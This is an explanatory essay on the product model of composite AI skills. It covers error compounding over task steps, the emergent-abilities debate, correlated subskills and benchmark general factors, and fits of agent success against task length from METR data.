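# When the product model of composite skills fails: correlated subskills, retries, verification and alternative routes

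## The product model and how to measure the sharpness of its curve

In the product model of composite skills, a task succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the chances of completing each step. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the model mainly to explain how a system can improve steadily at each part of a job and yet seem to become able to do the whole job all at once. Real tasks depart from the model when steps fail together, an agent notices a mistake and tries again, a checker rejects a bad answer, or a second route leads to the same result. Whether these departures make the gain on the whole task earlier, slower or more abrupt depends partly on how one measures abruptness.

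### The formula and its assumptions

Flight booking will serve as an example. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to describe how an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools, works through a plan. In a simplified version the agent looks at 33 flights, checks the timings, baggage allowance and airline reviews of each, and then picks one. That makes 100 steps. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and n is the number of steps, the composite success S is

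S = p^n.

If booking a flight takes 100 steps, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step books the correct flight in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%. When the steps differ in difficulty, S is the product of their separate probabilities.

The failure rate q = 1 − p is often easier to work with. For small q, the formula is approximately S = exp(−nq), where nq is the expected number of errors in the task. When nq is also small, the whole task fails about n times as often as a single step. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) uses the same arithmetic when it takes the error on a text made of k pieces to be k times the error on one piece. Even if the steps are not independent, the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing.

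Turned around, the formula gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a required success rate s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p), or roughly ln(1/s)/q.

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. When s is 50%, H is 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 steps if p is 99.9%. Raising the required success rate s from 50% to 90% divides H by about 6.6, whatever the value of p.

The product model assumes that the task needs every step, that the steps are independent, and that no error can be repaired. Each assumption can fail in flight booking. Getting a flight's baggage allowance wrong does no harm if its departure time already rules it out. An agent that misreads the baggage column will probably misread it for all 33 flights, so the 33 risks treated as separate in the formula are really one. And an agent that sees an odd total on the payment page may go back and find its mistake. A constant p is a further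 simplification, but p can vary without harming the model as long as the product uses the right value for each step. Sinha and colleagues adopt the assumptions only to derive the horizon formula, and in their own experiments step accuracy did not stay constant over a long task.

### The debate over emergent abilities

As language models grow, their prediction loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the word that comes next, falls smoothly. On some tasks, however, small models score near zero and larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. In the product model's best-known use in AI, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the suddenness comes from how the tasks are scored.

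Schaeffer and colleagues' main example is addition. Exact-match scoring gives one point only if every digit of the answer is right. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is a word, word fragment or digit. If the model gets each token right with probability p, the expected score for an answer of L tokens is p^L. The score can therefore stay close to zero and then rise sharply while the loss per token falls smoothly. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote "is not true". They keep the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

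"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the product model predicts. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, turned the jump in performance with model size into a gradual rise. A larger test set also showed that the small models scored above chance, which is easy to miss with a small one. At p = 0.95, a 100-step task succeeds 0.6% of the time, so a test with 100 such tasks would more often than not record no success.

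Part of the argument does not depend on products. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading involves no chain of steps. A model gets the point when the right option has the highest probability, so a gradual change in the probabilities makes the score on a question jump when the right option overtakes the others.

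The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the mathematics but drew a different conclusion from it in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, he wrote, but the probability of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height of the jump in centimetres, instead of whether the athlete clears the hurdle, removes the sharp rise. But many real tasks, especially reasoning, are like the hurdle, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. For those tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to whoever wants the task done. Barak added that people often cannot break a hard task into its parts before they have solved it, so even an exact forecast of the loss may not tell them which tasks the next model will manage. This seems right, and it means that "mirage" is a misleading word for the product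 effect, which is real for the user even if nothing abrupt happened inside the system.

Later work raises the possibility that the subskills themselves sometimes improve abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exam benchmarks. Performance rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to do addition from hundreds of different random starting points, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. The clusters remained when a continuous loss replaced exact match. The share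 of runs in the successful cluster changed smoothly with model size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the internals of language models with up to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models. The jump coincided with changes in the attention heads, the components that select which earlier words a model draws on. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the gain.

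These results come from small models and simple tasks, so they leave open how often the largest systems acquire abilities this way. Still, they count against the premise that p always rises smoothly. Where p jumps, the composite jumps too, and no change of metric will smooth it. Textbooks still treat the matter as open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher bar for new claims, which should survive changes of metric, prompt and data subset and come with evidence about the mechanism. Scoring, including the product effect, probably accounts for many of the reported cases, but it does not account for all of them.

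### Long outputs and last subskills

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and persistent critic of language models, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). If each token has probability e of leading out of the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the probability of success falls to one half at about 70 tokens if the error rate is 1%, and at about 700 if it is 0.1%. Miranda, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper on emergence, accepts the algebra but doubts the premises that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one.

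LeCun himself has qualified the argument. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that he called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. His slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed the premise that errors can't be repaired, pointing out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun describes systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best as "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). On that definition the argument may well be sound,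 but it covers only a model that writes straight ahead without searching or checking.

The product model also underlies the claim that AI capability may jump once the last missing subskill is learned. If every factor but one is close to 1, S is close to the remaining factor and rises when it does. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studies image generators on a synthetic task and presents a simple version in which a model can produce a combination only after it has learned each of the n separate abilities involved, and the learning curve looks sharper as n grows. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) uses a different mathematical setting to derive how a single linking fact can suddenly make many new inferences available.

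The order in which skills appear only partly supports the claim. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), 54 of the 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than their component tasks, but the other 22 emerged before at least one component. If a composite task requires all its component skills, a model cannot succeed at it more often than at its weakest component, whether or not the components are independent. So either the models had another way to do those 22 tasks, or the component tests required something that the composite tasks did not.

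### Location and width on two axes

We need to define sharpness before we can say how correlation or retries affect it. Two quantities describe the rise of S: its location, the point at which S reaches 50%, and its transition width, the distance over which S climbs from 10% to 90%. Both depend on the variable on the horizontal axis.

The first choice for the horizontal axis is the step success rate p. For the 100-step booking task, the task success rate S reaches 10% at p = 0.977 and 90% at p = 0.999. The width of this transition is 0.022, so an agent goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding within about two percentage points of step accuracy. The formula S = exp(−nq), where q = 1 − p, gives a width of roughly 2.2/n. A task ten times as long therefore has a transition one-tenth as wide, and in this sense composition creates sharpness.

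On a logarithmic axis for the failure rate q, equal distances represent equal factors. S is 10% when nq is about 2.30 and 90% when nq is about 0.105, so q differs by a factor of about 22 between these two points, whatever the value of n. The distance between them on this axis is therefore the same for every n.

| Steps (n) | p at S = 10% | p at S = 90% | Width in p | Fall in q from S = 10% to S = 90% |
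|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.195 | 19.6-fold |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 21.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.9977 | 0.9999 | 0.0022 | 21.8-fold |

On this axis, making a task longer shifts the curve but barely changes its steepness. (For a single step the fall is only 9-fold, so composition, if anything, widens the transition slightly.) The width approaches a constant only when the axis is the logarithm of the failure rate. Barak plotted the chance that k coins all come up heads against both p and the logarithm of p, and the rise narrows on both plots as k grows.

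Much disagreement about error compounding comes from reading the same relation on different axes. According to a version of LeCun's argument quoted on the same LessWrong page, halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", merely doubles the length of coherent output. Sinha and colleagues see that doubling as good news. They point out that an agent that improves from 99% to 99.5% per step gains only half a percentage point, which looks like stagnation on a short test, but can then handle tasks twice as long. By their calculation, the horizon can keep doubling at regular intervals even as the gains in p shrink. Both sides have the formula right but disagree about how hard it is to halve q.

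Log q is the natural axis if failure rates fall as a power of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training: q = aC^(−β), with a and β constant. Log q then falls in a straight line as log C rises, and the 22-fold fall in q that lifts success from 10% to 90% takes 22^(1/β) times as much compute. That is 22 times as much if β = 1 and nearly 500 times as much if β = 0.5. A task ten times longer needs 10^(1/β) times the compute to reach the same success rate, but its rise is no more abrupt. If failure rates halved every year, the climb from 10% to 90% would take almost four and a half years for both a 50-step task and a 5,000-step task, but it would happen between six and seven years later for the longer one.

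Some evidence supports the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues used one for the loss per token, though only as an illustration. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits −log(accuracy) = A/C^α to twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Substituting the power law for q into S = exp(−nq) gives the same form, with A equal to na. Curves fitted on smaller training runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points.

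This does not prove that the benchmarks are products of steps. Several of them are multiple-choice tests, and each accuracy is an average over many questions of different difficulty, so the same shape can have other causes. The range is also only 6.7-fold, while a full transition at β = 0.5 takes a several-hundredfold increase. Specific abilities do not always follow such laws either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the predictability of training loss with much less conclusive results for particular tasks, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites several papers that document failures to forecast task performance from loss. The power law for q is an assumption that is reasonable for averages over many tasks but doubtful for a single skill that a model may learn suddenly.

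It also requires q to keep falling toward zero. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main analysis that enough compute would bring perfect accuracy, but they also give a version with a ceiling because some benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Even a low floor on the failure rate greatly limits success on long tasks. If q can never drop below 0.2%, success on a 100-step task levels off at 82%, so the transition is never complete, and success on a 1,000-step task stays below 14% however much compute goes into training.

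## When subskills succeed or fail together

The size of the product model's error from a shared mistake, such as the misread baggage column, depends on how strongly the steps are correlated. People use "correlated" to mean two different things.

Steps are correlated within an attempt if an attempt that gets one step right is more likely to get the others right too. Subskills are correlated across models if models that are good at one tend to be good at the others. Neither implies the other. Suppose half of a group of models get each step right 85% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, and that each model's steps are independent. The subskills are perfectly correlated across the group, yet the product model holds exactly for every model. A researcher who pooled all the attempts would find an average step accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 20% on 20-step tasks. The product model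 predicts 12% from that average accuracy, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the steps within an attempt depend on each other.

### Bounds for steps within one attempt

The least reliable step sets an upper bound on S, however the steps depend on each other. A useful lower bound needs an assumption about the kind of dependence, and Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, supplied one while working on the reliability of machines at Boeing's research laboratories. They call a set of random variables associated if any two quantities computed from them have a non-negative covariance, provided that neither quantity ever falls when one of the variables rises. If we score each step 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the scores are associated, then

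P(all steps succeed) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The proof takes the steps one at a time. The score of step 1 and the product of all the other scores both satisfy the condition, so their covariance is not negative, and the chance S that all steps succeed is at least p₁ times the chance that the others do. The same argument applies to step 2, and so on. Under association, S therefore lies between the product of the steps' success rates and the success rate of the weakest step. The product model is thus the most pessimistic case for associated steps, although people often treat it as a neutral starting point.

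Non-negative covariance guarantees association between two steps, but with three or more steps, non-negative covariance between every pair does not guarantee it. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed half the time, independently, and step 3 succeeds if and only if exactly one of them does. Then each step succeeds half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. The product of the three success rates is 1/8, but all three steps can never succeed together.

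Association is still a reasonable assumption for many tasks. In *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), Esary and colleagues showed that independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that rise with them. So if each step depends on a shared condition, such as how well the agent understood the instructions, and on its own luck, the steps are associated as long as better understanding never makes any step worse. The paper also extends the theory from variables with finitely many values to the general case.

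The assumption fails when steps compete for the same resources. If an agent has a fixed budget of time or tokens, using more on one step leaves less for the others. In the extreme case, where every attempt fails at exactly one of ten steps chosen at random, the task never succeeds even though each step succeeds 90% of the time.

### Twenty steps at 90%

Take a task with 20 steps and p = 0.9 for each. If the steps are independent, S is 0.12. If they all succeed or all fail together, S is 0.90. For a case in between, let the step success rate r vary from attempt to attempt, because the agent sometimes starts with a better grasp of the task, and let the steps be independent once r is fixed. Suppose r follows a Beta(9,1) distribution, which has density 9r^8 between 0 and 1 and a mean of 0.9. The correlation between any two steps is then 1/11, or about 0.09, and S is the average of r^20:

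S = ∫ r^20 · 9r^8 dr = 9/29 ≈ 0.31.

A correlation that most people would call weak has multiplied the success rate by two and a half, because an attempt that has gone well so far is probably one with a high chance of success at every step. The agent gets the first step right with probability 9/10. If it does, its chance at the second is 10/11, and after 19 successes its chance at the twentieth is 28/29. The product of the twenty fractions is 9/29, because everything else cancels. In general, S is exactly the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. The product model goes wrong by using each step's overall chance instead.

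Another way to express the gain is the effective chain length, the number of independent steps that would give the same S if every step had to succeed. Here it is about 11 instead of 20. The gap between actual and effective length grows as the task gets longer. At 100 steps, the correlated task succeeds 8% of the time, against 0.003% under independence, and its effective chain length is only 24.

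But a correlation of 0.09 does not determine S. Suppose the agent misreads the task in 1% of attempts and then fails every step, while in the other 99% the steps are independent and each succeeds 90.9% of the time. The average step accuracy is still 90% and the correlation between any two steps is still 0.09, but S is now only 0.15. S is higher in the Beta example because the shared condition varies by degrees there and many attempts are considerably better than average, whereas here almost all attempts are close to average. A researcher who wants to predict success on long tasks would therefore have to measure how often long runs of steps succeed, not just the correlation between pairs of steps.

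### How correlation changes the curve

The table extends the Beta example to other values of p, all for 20 steps. Across each row, the correlation between steps stays constant as p increases.

| Correlation between steps | p at S = 10% | p at S = 90% | Width in p | q at S = 50% | Fall in q from S = 10% to S = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.891 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 20.7-fold |
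| 0.09 | 0.809 | 0.991 | 0.18 | 0.060 | 20.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.52 | 0.184 | 18.7-fold |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 9-fold |

Correlation makes the rise more gradual when plotted against step accuracy p. A correlation of 0.09 nearly doubles the transition width. When plotted against log q, the same correlation barely changes the width but shifts the whole rise to a failure rate 1.8 times as high. Even a correlation of 0.5 narrows the rise only slightly on this axis.

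This follows from the formula for small q. Independent steps give S ≈ exp(−20q), and the Beta model with a correlation of 0.09 gives S ≈ exp(−11.3q). The curves differ only in the number of steps, so the correlated task behaves like a shorter independent one. If failure rates halved every year, the agent would reach 50% success about ten months earlier than with independent steps, but the climb from 10% to 90% would still take a little over four years.

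The correlation may change as agents improve. Training may remove occasional slips faster than misunderstandings of the whole task, and a growing proportion of the remaining failures would then be shared across subskills. If an agent keeps misreading the task in 15% of attempts, S cannot exceed 85% and the transition never finishes, however accurate the agent is otherwise. Reliability engineers call a single fault that defeats several supposedly independent parts a common-cause failure. If developers fix the shared cause first, the correlation falls and the curve approaches the one for independent steps.

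### A published claim with the wrong sign

Positively correlated errors make success fall more slowly with task length than the product model predicts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) mistakenly argue the opposite in an appendix to *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours.

Their derivation starts correctly. If ε is the failure rate per step and the failures at any two steps have covariance ρε² > 0, the number of failed steps in a task of T steps has a larger variance than it would under independence. From this they infer that

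P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T−1)/2).

But a larger variance with the same average concentrates the failures in fewer attempts, which tends to leave more attempts with no failure at all. The inequality fails even for two steps. The chance that both succeed is p² plus their covariance, so a positive covariance always raises it. With p = 0.9 and a correlation of 0.09, both steps succeed 81.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% under independence and a maximum of 81.2% under the inequality. For the 20-step Beta example, the maximum under the inequality is 3%, and the true figure is 31%. In the main text, Khanal and colleagues also put the probability of failure at no less than some multiple of ε·e^(ρT). This bound can't hold for long enough tasks, because it grows without limit as tasks get longer and a probability can't exceed 1.

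The intuition behind the claim, that a confused agent tends to stay confused, is plausible but supports the opposite conclusion. Esary and colleagues proved association for a device that alternates between working and broken and tends to remain in its current state. Suppose an agent is confused at 10% of its steps and, once confused, has an even chance of still being confused at the next step. The probability of 20 clean steps in a row is then 0.30, compared with 0.12 if errors were independent. When a task needs every step, the first error makes it fail, so further errors in the same run do no additional harm.

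Khanal and colleagues were trying to explain results like those of Qwen3 30B, which completed 76% of the short tasks and 22% of the long ones. They had expected 33%, assuming that a long task is equivalent to four short ones. Positive association between steps cannot produce this shortfall if step accuracy stays the same. Later steps may be harder, accuracy may decline during a run, or a long task may amount to more than four short ones.

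The mistake also affects their advice, which is to prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate alone. If a developer removed the correlation in the 20-step example but left the error rate unchanged, the success rate would fall from 31% to 12%. Removing a shared cause of errors is still worth doing, but the benefit comes from having fewer errors.

### Subskills that improve together across models

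Correlation across models affects the composite curve differently, because it concerns when the subskills arrive. Let x be the logarithm of the compute used in training, and suppose that success at each subskill follows a logistic curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − m))),

where m is the midpoint, the value of x at which p is 50%. The units are such that each unit of x multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. A single subskill takes 4.4 of these units to climb from 10% to 90%.

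If several subskills have the same midpoint and each attempt's steps are independent, their product rises later and more steeply. For two subskills the width is 3.7 units, for 20 it is 3.1, and adding more barely changes it. The midpoint of the composite for 20 subskills comes 3.3 units after that of the parts. (On the log q axis, composition slightly widened the rise instead. The difference arises at the bottom of the logistic curve, where q is close to 1 and hardly moves while the odds are still growing.)

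If 19 of the 20 subskills share a midpoint and the last lags ten units behind, the others are almost perfect by the time the last one improves. The composite then follows the last subskill's curve and has the same width, 4.4 units. Spreading the midpoints evenly over the same ten units widens the composite much less, to about 3.3 units, because several subskills still improve close together at the end. Improving together therefore makes the composite steeper on this axis, but by less than a third, and the difference depends mostly on whether one subskill is far behind the rest.

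Plenty of evidence suggests that abilities rise together. Researchers usually collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and measure how much of the variation a single number per model can explain. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Factor analysis is similar but separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each. Psychologists have used both methods on human test scores since the early twentieth century, and they call the dominant dimension a general factor.

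Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both methods to a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main sample was 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation. An earlier analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The two results agree, but they are not independent because both draw on the same leaderboard. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which used other data and covered 591 models, found a somewhat weaker factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large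 language model evaluations*.

The pattern extends to narrower fields. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explains 82% of the variation among 83 models across six domains of creativity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first component explains 95% of the variation on cybersecurity tasks, but such a high figure means little with only ten models. In tests of humans, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

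Part of the general factor reflects when models were released. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which inflates correlations in any sample that spans several years. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%, though the uncertainty range included no fall. The adjusted figure is better for choosing between two current models, but removing the shared trend makes little sense when studying the shape of a composite curve over time, because that trend is part of what is being studied.

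Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The later group contained only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, so one unusual model could have produced the drop. Zhu's larger and later sample still has a strong first component, which makes a collapse of the general factor unlikely.

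Some abilities are almost unrelated across models, and others trade off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation. A model's strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to its truthfulness. Models that were stricter on the other refusal tests did worse on one benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard. A task that requires an assistant to be strict on some requests and lenient on others therefore combines subskills that tend to trade off, so a general improvement in models need not improve both.

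Averages over a benchmark can also hide differences between skills. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) uses three factors to analyse 5,055 models' answers to 858 individual questions. One factor is driven mainly by commonsense reasoning and another by resistance to common misconceptions. The paper fixed the number at three because the results were stable, which doesn't prove that one factor would have failed. Zhu tested the same issue by predicting scores on a held-out benchmark of professional or agentic work. The average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall, the average did better than the three factors.

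These analyses show that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another well. They are much weaker evidence that subskills share a midpoint, because correlation ignores differences in level. Two benchmarks can correlate perfectly even if every model scores 40 points lower on one of them. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a subskill that lags far behind in every model. Finding such a subskill would require absolute success rates on the parts of a task. Benchmark correlations also can't show whether steps fail together within an attempt, since each model contributes a single score per benchmark.

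### Repeated attempts at the same task

A further correlation is easy to confuse with the one between steps. When an agent attempts the same task twice, the two results tend to agree, because some tasks are harder for it than others. Let p_k be the agent's success rate on task k and m the average over all tasks. If attempts at a given task are independent, two attempts at a randomly chosen task both succeed with probability m² + Var(p_k). The covariance between the attempts is therefore Var(p_k), and the correlation is

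ρ = Var(p_k) / (m(1 − m)).

The correlation ρ between an agent's attempts at the same task is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, stress that ρ measures the spread of task difficulty. The attempts do not influence each other, and an agent that repeatedly attempted a single task would show no correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same quantity, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, to separate differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on a single task.

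In the Beta example, the step success rate r could vary between attempts, as when an agent happens to start well, or between tasks, as when some instructions are clearer than others. Average success on 20-step tasks is 31% either way. If r varies between attempts, a second try after a failure still succeeds 31% of the time. If r varies between tasks, a second try succeeds only 18% of the time after a failure and 59% of the time after a success. The correlation between attempts is then 0.41, even though the correlation between steps is only 0.09. Running the same tasks repeatedly can distinguish the two cases, since success rates from single runs are the same in both.

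Researchers who have run tasks repeatedly have found that difficulty varies widely between tasks. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models with up to 20 billion parameters on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The correlation between attempts at the same task ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. The average was 0.66 for the two models that reasoned before answering and 0.81 for the rest, which were prompted to give the answer first, so the highest correlations may not apply to systems that reason at length.

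A small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows a similar spread. It attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in about 20% of runs. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have failed all eight attempts on about 23 of them and almost certainly would not have solved any task every time. Instead, it never solved 83 tasks and always solved ten. Results varied within tasks 34% as much as they would across independent runs with a common success rate, which implies a correlation between attempts of about 0.66.

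## What success rates on longer tasks say about independence

Repeated runs show how much difficulty varies between tasks, but not how success changes with task length. Under the product model, if a longer task only adds more steps of the same kind, success falls exponentially with length, because each extra step multiplies the success rate by the same number. Most attempts to test this prediction use data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

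### A constant hazard

METR gives AI agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it, usually the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Length measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The current suite has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

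For each agent, METR fits the curve

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task length and β sets the steepness. Success is 50% when t = h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is an ordinary S-shaped logistic curve.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one parameter:

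S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the product model with each minute the task would take a human counted as one step. The hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, is constant, and the half-life h is the task length at which the success rate is 50%. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An hour's work has the same predicted success rate whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

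If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) = 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

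People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight of these half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4%, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the prediction as about 6%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

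### A falling hazard

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve a few weeks earlier:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s stretches or compresses the curve, and the shape parameter κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If κ is 0.6, the hazard falls over the course of the task, so doubling the task's length multiplies the accumulated risk by only about 1.5.

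Hamilton found κ significantly below 1 for every model. This convinced Ord, who would not have been persuaded by a better fit alone, because adding a parameter never makes a curve fit worse. Ord describes the values as clustering around 0.6, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. For people, κ was about 0.37. Newer models had a larger s, but κ hardly changed over the years.

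An agent with κ = 0.6 does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than an agent with κ = 1 and the same 50% horizon. It succeeds 84% of the time instead of 93% at a tenth of the horizon, and 6% instead of 0.1% at ten times the horizon.

κ therefore measures how sharply success falls with log task length. Under a Weibull curve, success falls from 90% to 10% when task length increases by a factor of 22^(1/κ). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length for METR's curve, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. This corresponds to β = 0.87 in the formula above. The slope and κ are both 0.6 only by a coincidence of units, but the two curves are about equally wide.

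| Curve | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Growth in length from S = 90% to S = 10% | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 3.1 | 22-fold | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 31-fold | 5.4 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 171-fold | 31 seconds |
| Logistic, 0.6 per doubling | 5.0 | 160-fold | 3.0 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (people) | 21 | about 4,200-fold | 0.4 seconds |

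So as tasks get longer, success falls far more gradually than the product model predicts, and the curves for recent models are flatter still. Zhao fitted METR's formula to the ten models with the longest horizons in the current data. His slopes imply that the 50% horizon is 4.0 times as long as the 80% horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, 5.7 times for GPT-5 and 9.8 times for Claude Opus 4.6. Tasks would have to become 1,400 times longer for Claude Opus 4.6's success rate to fall from 90% to 10%.

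### How far to trust the slope

The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 90% success at about 18 minutes and 10% at more than 400 hours. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so most of the curve between 50% and 10% is extrapolation. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) puts the metric's error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the latest models.

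Several other problems make the curves look flatter than they should. One is that the fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep slopes until March 2026, as METR (2026) describes in a note on its modelling choices. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The average slope of 0.6 dates from before the correction, so it is probably a little too shallow.

Failures on very easy tasks have a larger effect. The logistic curve gives them almost zero probability, so a few of them flatten the whole fit. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after counting all tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell by about 60%, to less than 4.5. Much of this model's apparent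 departure from a constant hazard therefore comes from the shortest tasks.

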